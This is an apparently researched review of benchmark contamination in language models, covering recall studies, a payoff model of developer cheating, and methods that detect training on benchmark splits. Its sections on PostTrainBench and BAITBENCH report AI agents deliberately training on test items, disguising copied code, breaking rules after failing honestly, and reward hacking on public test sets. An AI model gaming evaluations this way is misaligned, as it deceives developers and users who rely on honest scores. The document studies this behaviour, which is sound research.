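Recall also lowers loss below the floor in the scaling law. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated the lowest loss that clean pretraining could reach on the MATH test split with unlimited compute. Almost all of their models went below it when the training data included a single copy of the test split. By that extrapolation, no amount of clean training on the same kind of text would lower the loss as much as one leaked copy. Yet models trained with one copy gave almost no correct answers, which is another reason not to infer scores from loss.

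Models had more trouble recalling solutions that were longer or generated with more randomness. When Schaeffer and colleagues switched from always choosing the most likely token to ordinary random sampling, scores fell by a factor of about 2 for lightly contaminated models and by up to 40 for heavily contaminated ones. One wrong token can keep a model from reproducing the rest of a memorized solution. A leaked item with a one-word answer should therefore be easier to exploit than one that needs a page of working.

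More training on other text weakens a model's recall of leaked items. Developers often train well past about 20 tokens per parameter, the point that makes the best use of their computing budget. Schaeffer and colleagues trained models on fresh text for up to 16 times that long. Clean models got better at predicting the MATH test split, while heavily contaminated ones got worse as the leaked copies became a smaller share of their training data.

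Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, found the same pattern on seven multiple-choice benchmarks. They inserted some questions into the pretraining data between 4 and 144 times, held others out, and measured the difference in accuracy. For a model with 350 million parameters, the difference was 11 percentage points after 4 repetitions and 51 after 144. With the amount of text held constant, larger models recalled more. After 4 repetitions, the difference was 5 points for a model with 124 million parameters and 20 points for one with 1.6 billion.

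The gap shrank with further training. For the smallest model, 12 repetitions raised accuracy by 18 points when it was trained on twice the compute-optimal amount of text, but had no detectable effect at 15 times the compute-optimal amount. Separately, Bordt and colleagues showed a partly trained 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-7B, benchmark questions four times, which raised its accuracy on them by an average of 17 points. They then continued its normal pretraining for 13% of the remaining time, and 87% of the gain disappeared, leaving about two points.

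This design measures only recall, because it subtracts the score on held-out questions from the same benchmarks. If the leaked questions also taught the model something general about those benchmarks, both scores would rise and the gain would cancel out. On MuSR, the same subtraction would give 0.6 points and miss a gain of more than 20. Contamination that looks "forgotten" may therefore still have improved the model's performance on those benchmarks.

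Dilution is a separate effect from scarcity, although both involve the amount of other data. With scarcity, a leaked item is worth less to learn from when the model gets plenty of data for the same skill. With dilution, the model's recall of the item can fade after training on any large volume of text, and the text in these experiments was ordinary pretraining material. A model could therefore forget a leaked test item after training on a trillion words about something else, even if data for the tested skill were still scarce.

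Training on other data for the same skill can also make a model forget memorized answers. When Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on MATH's training split, those with fewer than 10 copies of the test split in pretraining got better at predicting it, while those with more got worse. On altered problems, which were new to every model, fine-tuning helped in 14 of 17 cases. The contaminated models were learning some mathematics while forgetting memorized solutions, and for models this small the forgetting had the larger effect.

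### Too little data to benefit

Machine translation lets researchers compare skills with different amounts of training data, since some languages have far more text online than others. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens, after removing any test examples they found. They then trained contaminated versions with 1, 10 or 100 copies of translation test sets. They measured translation quality in BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with a human translation.

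Leaking both the original sentence and its translation raised the larger model's score by up to 30 points and the smaller model's by about 9. Leaking only one side had small and inconsistent effects. Gains were up to 26 points smaller on a clean test set from the following year than on the leaked one, so most of the largest gains came from recall. Contamination spread evenly through pretraining had the most lasting effect, while an early burst raised scores sharply but the gain shrank with later training.

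Kocyigit and colleagues deliberately included no training text in Acehnese, Wolof or Yoruba apart from the leaked items. Those items were of almost no use, although by the simple argument from scarcity they should have helped most in these languages. Even with 100 copies, the larger model's score for translating into English went from 1.4 to 1.3 for Yoruba and from 1.5 to 1.8 for Wolof. This resembles the flat start of the learning curve that Hestness and colleagues described, except that here even recall failed. A model apparently needs some grasp of a language before it can memorize translations from it.

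Among the languages with more training data, contamination helped more with translating out of English than into it, and the models were worse at translating out of English to begin with. Together, the results suggest that leaked items help most where a model has some ability but still makes many mistakes, less where it is already good, and not at all where it has no ability.

The evidence for that pattern is indirect. Kocyigit and colleagues didn't vary the amount of text for any one language, and reversing the direction of translation changes more than just the supply of data. The three languages without training text also came from a different test collection. Because pretraining is expensive, they trained each model from only one random starting point. Still, the failure in the three languages is clear enough to rule out the idea that a leaked item always becomes more valuable as other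 data gets scarcer. Large language models never lack relevant training text so completely for GSM8K and MATH, since they have all read a lot of English and some mathematics.

### Contamination at one remove

Developers often train one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. If the teacher has trained on test items, the student might pick up some knowledge of them without seeing them. Luo, Vázquez and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation as Decontamination?*, tested this on eight text-classification benchmarks. The student's gains were always smaller than those from direct contamination, and were statistically significant in only two cases.

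The exceptions occurred mainly when the student's legitimate training data was unlike the test. To test whether this mismatch was the cause, Luo and colleagues took two benchmarks on which the teacher's test knowledge had made almost no difference and made the training data progressively less like the test. As they did so, the student gained more from the teacher's test knowledge.

This experiment comes closest of them all to varying scarcity while holding the benchmark fixed, if scarcity means a lack of examples that resemble the test. It supports the argument that test knowledge is worth more to a model without suitable data of its own. But sorting texts is much simpler than solving a word problem, and the student received the test knowledge secondhand, so the result doesn't show how much GSM8K items would be worth to a developer with few other math problems.

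## Whether scarcity leads to more contamination

Leaked test items could be more useful when other data is scarce, even if developers don't use them more often. Scarcity may also make deliberate contamination more common and accidental contamination less common. A developer who is short of data has more reason to use test items on purpose. Accidental contamination happens because people copy test items, discuss them online and write similar exercises, and they do this less for skills that few people write about.

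### What a developer gains and risks

Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *GAPERON*, model contamination as a game between developers. Each developer chooses a contamination level, *c*, from 0 (no benchmark data in training) to 1 (nothing else), and receives a payoff of

*m*(*c* − *c̄*) − *γ* − *αc* − *βp*(*c*)

The first term is the gain from higher reported scores. Because people compare models, the gain depends on how far *c* exceeds *c̄*, the average level among the other developers. The number *m* sets how much each unit of that lead is worth, and it could be large because leaderboard rank correlates with commercial adoption (*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, 2026).

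The other three terms are costs. The entry cost, *γ*, is fixed and applies to any contamination at all. The running cost, *αc*, grows with the level of contamination, because training on benchmarks can make a model worse at other things, such as writing good prose. The expected penalty is the probability of detection, *p*(*c*), times the size of the penalty, *β*. The probability rises from 0 for a clean model to 1 for a model trained only on benchmark data.

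The other developers' average lowers a developer's payoff by the same amount whatever that developer does, so it doesn't affect the choice. If *α* is at least as large as *m*, contamination is never worthwhile. Otherwise, the payoff from contaminating is highest where *βp′*(*c*) = *m* − *α*, the point at which a small increase in *c* adds as much to the expected penalty as to the gain. Even then, contamination is worthwhile only if the gain left after the expected penalty covers the entry cost.

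Suppose *p*(*c*) = *c*², *m* = 10, *α* = 2, *β* = 20 and *γ* = 0.5. The condition becomes 40*c* = 8, so the best level is 0.2. At that level, the developer gains 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 after running costs and loses 20 × 0.04 = 0.8 in expected penalties. The remaining 0.8 is more than the entry cost of 0.5, so the developer contaminates. If the penalty doubles to 40, the best level falls to 0.1 and only 0.4 remains, which is less than the entry cost, so the developer does not contaminate.

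Developers who face the same numbers all choose the same level of contamination, so none of them gets a lead. With the original penalty, each loses 1.7 compared with nobody contaminating: 0.5 to enter, 0.4 in running costs and 0.8 in expected penalties. A developer who alone stayed clean would do even worse, losing 2 by falling behind the others. Developers could therefore all contaminate even if they would all prefer clean benchmarks.

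Godey and colleagues think that *m* probably exceeds *α* in practice, because the field values well-known benchmarks more than the perceived quality of a model's writing. They also know of no method that reliably detects mild contamination. When they built a family of open French and English models, they decided not to remove benchmark items from their training data. They could not tell whether removing them was in their interest, since they would be comparing their models with others whose developers might not have done so.

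This is a rare first-hand account of the incentive, but scarcity had little to do with it, since the models trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. The contamination also falls between deliberate and accidental, because Godey and colleagues didn't purposely add test items to those models' training data but knowingly left in any that came from the web.

Godey and colleagues did deliberately add test sets to a separate, openly labeled version called Garlic. Even when test sets made up as much as 75% of the final training mix, Garlic only modestly outscored comparable open models. The straight-line gain in the first term therefore overstates the benefit of heavy contamination, as they acknowledge.

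### Adding scarcity to the model

The game has no term for scarcity. To add one, we can define *h*, a quantity Godey and colleagues don't use, as the cost of achieving the same gain in score with legitimate data. A developer who wants the gain faces a cost of *h* with legitimate data, or *γ* + *αc* + *βp*(*c*) with contamination. Scarcity raises *h*, which makes contamination more attractive by comparison.

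In an invented example that ignores *γ* and *α*, legitimate data costs a developer $500,000, and using test items instead carries a 10% chance of detection. Contamination is cheaper unless 10% of the penalty exceeds $500,000, so the penalty must be more than $5 million to deter it. If the chance of detection were 1%, the penalty would have to be more than $50 million. If equally good data were free to download, *h* would be zero, and almost any penalty would deter contamination.

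Practice material may never raise a benchmark score as much as memorizing the test does. Plentiful data therefore removes the incentive to train on the test only for the gains that a developer could also get honestly.

The developer can also forgo the higher score. If that score is worth only $200,000, the developer won't spend $500,000 on legitimate data, and a penalty of $2 million is enough to deter contamination. Scarcity therefore increases the temptation only until legitimate data costs as much as the score is worth. For a benchmark like EsoLang-Bench, whose languages have almost no commercial use, the score may be worth close to nothing.

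Scarcity might also make detection more likely. A sudden improvement at a skill with hardly any training data looks more suspicious than one at Python. If that suspicion raised the chance of detection in the example from 10% to 25%, the penalty needed to deter contamination would fall from $5 million to $2 million. The extended model therefore predicts more deliberate contamination where data is scarce, if developers care about the score and scarcity doesn't make them much easier to catch.

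### Human developers

There is little evidence about how human developers respond to scarcity. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (2026) examines Bloomz, an open multilingual model whose developers trained it on FLORES, a translation benchmark that covers about 200 languages. Translated text is hard to find for some of them, such as Bambara and Fon, so the case fits the argument that scarcity leads to contamination. But FLORES also covers English, Spanish and Chinese, and the developers may simply have wanted a convenient collection in many languages.

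*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes a case where all the conditions for temptation were present. OpenAI funded the creation of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, and both parties kept the arrangement secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model. OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on the problems. Experts have to write such problems by hand, so *h* is high, while the secrecy and the verbal promise kept both the chance of detection and the likely penalty low. However, nobody has shown that OpenAI broke its promise, so the case is evidence that the incentive existed but not that OpenAI acted on it.

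Neither case can show whether scarcity changes behavior, because neither includes a comparison. We would need to see the same developers choose between honest and dishonest methods for several skills, some with plenty of training data and some with little. Companies don't volunteer for such experiments, but researchers have run similar ones on AI agents, which are language models that can write and run code over many steps without supervision.

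### AI agents that train other models

Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) asked agents to train small language models in *PostTrainBench*. In each run, an agent received one of four base models (1.7 to 4 billion parameters) and had to raise the model's score on one of seven benchmarks. The agent had 10 hours on a single processor and free use of the internet, but no training data, so it had to find or write its own. The benchmarks were GSM8K, the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, HumanEval, GPQA (graduate-level science questions), BFCL (which tests whether a model can call software functions correctly), the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, and an easier version of HealthBench, which tests health advice.

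The instructions forbade agents from training on test questions or answers, altering the scoring script, or submitting any model other than the one they were given. Another language model then inspected the code from each run and flagged violations. A flagged run received only the base model's original score, but the instructions didn't mention this penalty.

The best agent averaged 23.2% across the benchmarks, compared with 51.1% for the versions of the same models that their makers had trained and released. The abstract of the version of *PostTrainBench* published at the ICML 2026 conference reports 27.9% for the best agent. Most agents noted the rule against contamination and looked for other datasets, but an extended round of testing still produced 23 contamination flags across five agents.

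| Agent | Contamination flags | Benchmarks involved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 in 84 runs | HumanEval (8 flags), others including BFCL |
| Kimi K2.5 | Number not reported | Four, including HumanEval and HealthBench |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Number not reported | GPQA and BFCL |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 1 substantive flag | Not reported |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | None |

HumanEval accounted for two-thirds of the flags for Claude Opus 4.6. That agent had 12 runs on each benchmark, so if each flag came from a separate run, the judge flagged 8 of its 12 HumanEval runs and 4 of the other 72. If scarcity drove contamination, HumanEval should have had few flags, because practice material for short Python functions is easy to find. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 assembled 203,178 coding examples and wrote a filter to remove any that contained HumanEval's function names.

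Some of those flags may be a side effect of abundant data. Opus 4.6 used a popular collection of coding exercises that contains problems derived from HumanEval, and an agent could use it without realizing they were there. Other violations were plainly deliberate. In one run, Opus 4.6 added the suffix "_custom" to the names of copied functions but left their logic, descriptions and test cases unchanged.

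The flags for MiniMax M2.5 fit the argument from scarcity better. The model loaded all 448 GPQA questions, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that the aim was "to overfit to GPQA". GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, which are harder to find with reliable answers than Python exercises. BFCL is less informative, because its test data is labeled "train" on Hugging Face. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained three of the four base models on that data, and Rank and colleagues think it often failed to recognize it as test data.

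These results can't show whether scarcity leads to more contamination. Rank and colleagues don't give the number of flags for each benchmark or measure how much training data was available for each. The benchmarks also differ in how easily an agent can find the test items or reproduce them from memory. Even a pattern across the seven benchmarks would be weak evidence, because there were only 23 flags and more than half came from one agent.

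Two violations of other rules look more like what the argument predicts. While training a model for creative writing, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to generate training data through OpenAI's paid service, and spent several hours on public datasets instead. Its models kept producing garbled text, and with about three hours left it used the service. Rank and colleagues suspect that the rule was no longer in the agent's working memory by then. Kimi K2.5, after repeated failures, submitted a finished model it had downloaded. In both runs the agent broke a rule only after honest methods had failed. But Rank and colleagues stress that desperation doesn't explain the overall pattern, since the highest-scoring agent also broke the rules most often.

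### Varying the amount of honest data

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing scarcity because it varied the amount of data while keeping the kind of task fixed. It began with a few small reruns of *PostTrainBench* without the explicit prohibitions. On HumanEval, the agent cheated in four of five runs and scored 70.1% to 99.4% within four hours. The best run under the original rules took 10 hours and scored 67.7%, with a larger base model. Without an explicit prohibition, then, the agent was willing to cheat even though honest coding data was plentiful.

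The main experiment used tables of invented numbers. An agent had to predict one column from the others and raise its score on a public test set, while the researchers kept a second test set hidden. Each task contained a shortcut that worked only on the public set. In one task, rows came in groups, as if several readings had come from the same device, and the same groups appeared in both the training data and the public test. An agent could look up a group's average in the training data instead of learning the general rule. The hidden test contained new groups, so the lookup did not help there.

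In another task, the public test rows had near-duplicates in the training data, so an agent could copy their answers. In the third, the answers were coin flips, so an agent could consistently score above 50% only by fitting the public answers.

Seven agents attempted 180 runs each, on tables of 100, 10,000 or 100,000 rows. Two language models judged whether the submitted solution was reward hacking, which means raising a score by a method that defeats the purpose of the task. They judged that it was in 57.1% of cases. The rate fell as the tables grew:

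| Rows of data | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| 100 | 70.7% |
| 10,000 | 52.7% |
| 100,000 | 47.9% |

Prasad and colleagues suggest that larger tables make the honest pattern easier to learn, so agents have less need of the shortcut. This is the best experimental support for the idea that scarcity encourages cheating, but it has weaknesses. The rate didn't fall in the task with shared groups, where the shortcut remained the easiest way to a high score however much data the agent had. The coin-flip task had no honest pattern to learn at any table size, so more data couldn't have made honest work easier.

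Smaller tables also had smaller public tests, because one-fifth of the rows went to the public test. The smallest tables had only 20 test rows, so some solutions may have looked dishonest because they happened to do much better on the public test than on the hidden one. Even if the whole fall was real, agents still took the shortcut nearly half the time with 100,000 rows.

A warning against such shortcuts had a smaller effect than the amount of data. It lowered the cheating rate by 6.2 points on average, and most of that came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate was 8.3 points higher with the warning. In the payoff model, a rule without a stated penalty leaves *β* close to zero, so perhaps we shouldn't expect it to deter much.

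These results don't carry over easily to human developers. A company has customers, a reputation and employees who might reveal cheating, which should make it more cautious, at least with test splits, than an agent with one score to maximize and a deadline. The shortcuts in *BAITBENCH* also differ from training on a benchmark, since an agent could exploit two of them using only the training data it was given.

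The findings matter more directly when a developer has agents do the training. An agent could then deliberately train on benchmark data, and the developer could release a contaminated model without intending to cheat.

### Accidents in Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues searched about 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's training data and found contamination that they consider likely to be accidental. The data contained semantic duplicates of every problem in MBPP and 76% of those in CodeForces, two benchmarks for which material is plentiful, but none for MuSR, whose murder mysteries resemble little else on the web.

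Those percentages depend on how many training texts are checked for each item. For about 90% of MBPP items, the closest training text was a duplicate. For CodeForces the figure was 28.4%, and it rose to 76% when the researchers checked the 100 closest texts in each of five datasets. But checking more pairs also gives a judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly accepted 1% of pairs, and its errors were independent, 63% of items would have at least one false duplicate among 100 pairs.

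Spiesberger and colleagues had a second, stronger model recheck the pairs the first one accepted, which should have removed many such errors. The first model also missed some real duplicates, including 30.4% of one type in CodeForces. The exact figure for CodeForces is therefore uncertain, but the contrast with MuSR isn't in doubt. The best match for any MuSR item scored around 0.4 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, while most of the coding pairs above 0.8 were duplicates.

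Within CodeForces, easier problems were more likely to have duplicates. This comparison is useful because all the problems share a source and a format. People probably write more about easy problems, which would support the idea that accidental contamination increases with the amount of material available. But easy problems also tend to use a few standard methods, so two authors are more likely to write equivalent problems independently.

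ZebraLogic doesn't fit this pattern. Spiesberger and colleagues found few duplicates of its puzzles other than exact copies, and most of the similar texts were much simpler. Hard logic puzzles were therefore scarce in Olmo 3's data, yet about half of the test set had leaked into it, including 70% or more of the puzzles on grids of four by four or larger. The copies were in the data for reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for correct answers. Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage, and the researchers think the copies probably explain the increase.

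They don't explain how the copies got there. Scarcity may have contributed, because there are few sources of hard logic puzzles with checkable answers, and benchmarks are one of them.

### Volume and share

Accidental contamination can come from the volume of material a developer collects or from the share of it that comes from benchmarks. Suppose a developer collects 10 million Python exercises, and only one in 1,000 duplicates an item from a benchmark of 400. That makes 10,000 duplicates, or an average of 25 per item. Another developer can find only 2,000 hard logic puzzles, but 500 of them are copies of different items from a benchmark of 1,000, so the collection contains half the test.

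Contaminated examples are more numerous in fields with plentiful data, but they make up a larger share of the data in fields where it is scarce. We should expect reworded duplicates mainly in plentiful fields, where many people write similar exercises independently. Exact copies can turn up in either kind of field, and in a scarce one a single careless download could bring in most of a benchmark.

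*Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) reports a search of a collection of training text for the openings of more than 2,000 FLORES examples in each of 208 languages, many with little text online. The search found no matches for 72% of the languages. Samoan was the one extreme exception, with 7,155 matches, or more than three per example. Scarcity usually went with no contamination, but the worst case was also in a language with little text. The low rates partly reflect the compilers' efforts to keep FLORES out of the collection.

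### Exact copies on the web

The *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, an online tool released with *Infini-gram mini* (2025), searches large collections of web text for exact matches to benchmark items. The table shows the percentage of items it counts as contaminated in DCLM-baseline, a filtered collection of web text from before 2023, and the lowest and highest percentages across six web crawls from 2025.

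| Benchmark | DCLM-baseline | Lowest 2025 crawl | Highest 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 28.4% | 9.0% | 13.5% |
| GPQA | 0.0% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| GSM8K | 0.4% | 0.7% | 74.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 0.0% | 3.3% | 40.0% |
| MBPP | 0.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| HumanEval | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |

MMLU has far more matches than GPQA, as we would expect if plentiful material led to more accidental contamination. MMLU covers ordinary school and professional subjects, and its creators took many of the questions from practice exams that were already online. Godey and colleagues found a teaching website that contained much of MMLU's electrical engineering section, with answers and explanations. Experts wrote GPQA's questions from scratch. The comparison in DCLM-baseline is unfair because GPQA didn't appear until late 2023, but MMLU's rate is still several times higher in the 2025 crawls, which allow a fairer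 comparison.

People don't necessarily copy a test just because similar material is plentiful. Python exercises are among the most plentiful kinds of practice material, yet the monitor detects almost no exact copies of the coding benchmarks MBPP or HumanEval. Spiesberger and colleagues found many more copies because they also counted reworded exercises.

The contamination rates for mathematics vary too much between crawls for the supply of data to explain them. GSM8K's rate was 0.7% in one crawl, 74.2% in the next and 7.3% in the one after that. The amount of grade-school mathematics on the web can't have changed that much in a few weeks. More likely, the crawler happened to pick up a page or file that contained most of the benchmark. A developer's exposure to contamination therefore depends partly on which crawls it uses.

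### How filters multiply accidents

A developer's choice of filter also affects how many of these copies end up in the training data. Godey and colleagues searched the training data of two earlier versions of Olmo for MMLU questions and found exact matches for 1% of the questions in the first version and 24% in the second. Some matches were false positives, since a question such as "Which of the following statements is true?" can appear in unrelated text. But the second version did use DCLM's web text, which included the teaching website.

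Godey and colleagues suspected that quality filters, which developers use to score web pages and keep only the best, had made contamination worse. To test this, they hid 35 benchmark items among 99,965 web documents and ran four filters over all of them. The DCLM filter, which the Olmo team had used for the second version of its model, ranked every MMLU and GSM8K item in the top 5%. If a developer kept only that 5%, those items would become 20 times as common in the remaining data.

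The DCLM filter had learned to score text higher when it resembles worked instructions and simple explanations on Reddit, and a test question with its solution looks much like that kind of text. The filter that Godey and colleagues built for their own data gives higher scores to clear and accurate writing in general, and it didn't noticeably favor benchmark items.

Scarcity also contributes to contamination that developers don't intend. The web has plenty of text, but much less that explains things well, so developers filter for it. In doing so they select pages that look like exams, some of which are actual exams. This can greatly increase the number of test items in their training data.

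### Are benchmarks for scarce skills more vulnerable?

The claim is most plausible for deliberate contamination. It follows from the payoff model when developers value the score and don't expect to get caught, and the results of *BAITBENCH* give it some support. The flags in *PostTrainBench* are some evidence against it, and neither experiment involved human developers. Xu and colleagues' statement about temptation is a reasonable guess about developers' incentives, but nobody has yet confirmed it in human developers.

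In Olmo 3, skills with plentiful data had far more accidental semantic duplicates than skills with scarce data, which contradicts the claim that scarcity leads to more contamination. Exact copies have no clear relationship to scarcity. MMLU has many and HumanEval has few, although data is plentiful for both, while ZebraLogic and Samoan had very large leaks even though data is scarce. An auditor who chose a testbed only because data was scarce could easily miss the most common kind of contamination.

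A fairer test would use the same items throughout and vary only the supply of other data. Translated benchmarks come close, because a problem can stay the same while the amount of text in its language changes. MGSM, for example, has 250 GSM8K problems translated into ten languages, from Spanish and German to Swahili and Telugu.

So far, audits of multilingual benchmarks have found contamination too widespread to show whether scarcity leads to more of it. *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks* (2024) tested seven models on seven benchmarks and found signs of contamination in almost every combination. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) collects such results and lists FLORES as contaminated in all seven models that have a result for it.

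Translations also tend to leak together. The crawl contained 74.2% of GSM8K and 72.8% of MGSM, so a study of this kind would have to show that the languages leaked separately before attributing any difference to scarcity.

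## Detecting the use of benchmark data by comparing splits

When a developer keeps its training data secret, an auditor has to rely on the model's behavior. Xu and colleagues compared how well models could predict the exact wording of items in the training and test splits of benchmarks.

### Two measures of familiarity

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity summarizes how well it predicts a passage of *t* tokens:

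perplexity = exp( −(1/*t*) × Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | all earlier tokens) )

The sum runs over the tokens that appear in the passage. A model that gives each of them a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2, and one that gives each a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, so a lower perplexity means the text is more familiar to the model. Xu and colleagues calculated perplexity only on the solutions, because developers sometimes train a model to produce solutions without training it to predict the questions.

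Their other measure is n-gram accuracy, where an n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive tokens. They joined each question to its solution and picked five random starting points in the combined text. At each one, they gave the model everything up to that point and checked whether its next five tokens matched the original exactly. They repeated the test with runs of ten. For *S* items and *K* starting points per item,

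n-gram accuracy = (1/*SK*) × Σᵢ Σⱼ *I*ᵢⱼ

where *I*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the model gets the whole run right at starting point *j* of item *i*, and 0 otherwise.

N-gram accuracy rises steeply with familiarity because one wrong token makes the whole n-gram count as wrong. If a model predicted 80% of tokens correctly and its errors were independent, it would complete about 33% of 5-grams. At 95%, it would complete about 77%. An auditor can also compute n-gram accuracy from the model's output alone, so it can be used on a closed model whose developer doesn't reveal token probabilities.

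### From familiarity to a comparison

Neither measure means much alone, because a strong model predicts most mathematical text well. For comparison, the auditor needs similar text that the model has not seen. New exam questions that match a benchmark in difficulty are hard to find, so Xu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 reword the benchmark items, keeping the numbers and the reasoning. In one GSM8K problem, Hana sells 4/7 of her stamp collection for $28. In the reworded version, she receives $28 by selling 4/7 of it. They made three reworded versions of each benchmark and averaged the results to reduce the effect of any one wording.

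If *M*(ori) is the model's n-gram accuracy on the original items and *M*(ref) its average accuracy on the reworded ones, then

Δ = *M*(ori) − *M*(ref)

δ = Δ / *M*(ori) × 100%

Dividing by *M*(ori) makes models of different abilities easier to compare. The subtraction is reversed for perplexity, which is lower for familiar text.

Qwen-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, completed 38.47% of 5-grams in the original GSM8K training items and 21.52% in the reworded ones. Δ is therefore 16.95 percentage points, and δ is 16.95 / 38.47, or 44.06%. On the test split, it completed 22.30% and 20.40%, so δ is only 8.52%. The last step is to subtract:

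δ(train−test) = δ(train) − δ(test) = 44.06 − 8.52 = 35.54

The subtraction matters because GPT-3.5 has a distinctive style, which some models predict better than others. Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, had a perplexity of 4.17 on the original GSM8K training solutions and 3.76 on the reworded ones, giving a δ of −9.83%. Perhaps this is because Microsoft trained it largely on machine-written text. Its δ on the test split was similar, at −8.09%, so the difference between the splits was only −1.74 percentage points. With a single split, the auditor could not have separated the effect of GPT-3.5's style from the effect of training on the benchmark.

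### Reading the result

A large positive δ(train−test) suggests that the model was trained on the training split, and a clearly negative value suggests that the test split leaked into its training data. A value near zero could mean that the model saw neither split, or that it saw both about equally.

The separate values for each split can help to resolve that ambiguity. These are the audit's 5-gram results for four models:

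| Model | Benchmark | δ(train) | δ(test) | δ(train−test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 6.21 | 5.25 | 0.96 |
| Qwen-7B | GSM8K | 44.06 | 8.52 | 35.54 |
| Aquila2-34B | GSM8K | 54.28 | 31.16 | 23.12 |
| Mistral-7B | MATH | 5.68 | 6.17 | −0.49 |
| Qwen-14B | MATH | 34.19 | 31.04 | 3.15 |

On MATH, the difference between splits is near zero for both Qwen-14B and Mistral-7B. But when GPT-3.5 reworded the items, Qwen-14B lost about a third of its accuracy on both splits, while Mistral-7B lost about 6%. The most likely explanation is that Qwen-14B had seen much of both splits.

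Aquila2-34B's training data accidentally included the whole GSM8K test split, but its difference is strongly positive because the model had learned the training split even better. An auditor looking only at the last column would have concluded that it had trained on permitted data. The comparison is therefore much better at detecting use of the training split than of the test split.

### Checking the method on a known case

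To test the method, Xu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on 1,000 items from each benchmark in separate runs and held out another 1,000. In some runs the model learned to predict the full text, as in pretraining, and in others only the solutions, as in fine-tuning. The table shows δ on seen items minus δ on unseen items.

| Training | GSM8K, 5-grams | MATH, 5-grams | GSM8K, perplexity | MATH, perplexity |
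|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.85 | −0.07 | −0.94 | 0.80 |
| Full text | 8.44 | 8.23 | 15.34 | 20.04 |
| Solutions only | 8.75 | 10.07 | 19.34 | 23.25 |

Training raised the difference in every case, and perplexity separated the trained models from the untrained one more clearly than 5-grams did. The 5-gram result on GSM8K is the least convincing, because the difference was already 4.85 before any training. Mistral-7B completed only about 17% of 5-grams then, so a one-percentage-point change in accuracy moves δ by about six points. Small chance differences between two batches of questions could easily produce a value of 4 or 5.

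The model also became more familiar with items it had not seen. On GSM8K, δ for the unseen items rose from 2.71 to 9.13 after training on solutions and to 11.97 after training on full text. Qwen-7B's δ of 8.52 on the test split could therefore come entirely from training on the training split, but Aquila2-34B's δ of 31.16 is harder to explain that way.

An auditor also cannot use these runs to convert a difference into an amount of leakage. The runs made 20 passes over the GSM8K items and 8 over the MATH items, and Xu and colleagues intended this direct training to give an upper bound. However, Qwen-7B's difference on GSM8K was about four times as large as the one from the GSM8K training.

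### The 2024 audit

Xu and colleagues then applied the method to 31 open models, using up to 3,000 items from each split. Seven had 5-gram differences above 20 on GSM8K: three from the Qwen family, two from InternLM2 and two from Aquila2. The same families also ranked near the top by perplexity, and most of these models stood out on MATH too. The Llama models and Mistral-7B had differences close to zero. The researchers concluded that about half of the models might have been trained on benchmark training data to improve their mathematics. These models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the results are not evidence about their successors.

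Two of the findings fit what developers had disclosed. According to Xu and colleagues, Aquila2's developers acknowledged in its documentation that they had trained on GSM8K data. InternLM2's technical report described an extra stage of pretraining on science and mathematics, which Xu and colleagues suspected had included the GSM8K training split. The "Base" versions of InternLM2, which skipped that stage, had differences of −3.21 (7 billion parameters) and −2.42 (20 billion), while the versions that went through it had differences of 30.12 and 29.11. This comparison is the audit's best evidence that the method works on real models, because the extra stage is the main known difference between the versions.

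The evidence against Qwen is less direct. The audit cites no admission by Qwen's developers that they used GSM8K, but it lists Qwen among the models whose developers openly mixed supervised data, such as questions with answers, into pretraining.

N-gram accuracy can also pick out individual items, since a model that correctly completes the 5-gram at all five starting points has probably seen the item. Qwen-1.8B did this for 223 of the 3,000 GSM8K training items in the sample but for none of the 1,319 test items. At the training rate, it would have completed about 98 test items, so chance can't explain the difference. On MATH, it completed 67 training items and 25 test items, which suggests that some of the test split had leaked too.

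However, five runs of five tokens cover only part of an item, and some mathematical writing is predictable. A model might complete a few solutions without having seen them, so the 25 test items are better treated as reasons to investigate than as proof. Phi-1.5, which is much weaker at mathematics, completed none in either benchmark.

### What the comparison misses

Exact matching fails when developers change the format of the data. GSM8K's solutions mark the final answer with four hash signs, but Aquila2-34B consistently wrote "The answer is" instead. As a result, no test item matched at all five starting points, although the model had trained on the entire test split. ChatGLM2-6B often wrote its answers in a format common in MATH where GSM8K has hash signs. It ranked ninth on 5-grams but fifth on perplexity, which doesn't require exact matches.

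Rewording can also make training data harder to detect with perplexity tests. A model trained on reworded benchmark questions, such as those in MetaMathQA, would assign lower perplexity to the auditor's paraphrases, so the gap between original and reworded items would shrink even though the model had learned a great deal from the benchmark.

Percentages based on small numbers can mislead in the other direction. Phi-2 had a difference of 20.65, close to that of Qwen-1.8B, on GSM8K with 10-grams. But its accuracy on the training split had fallen by only 1.84 percentage points, from 8.61% to 6.77%. Xu and colleagues warn that δ is unreliable in such cases.

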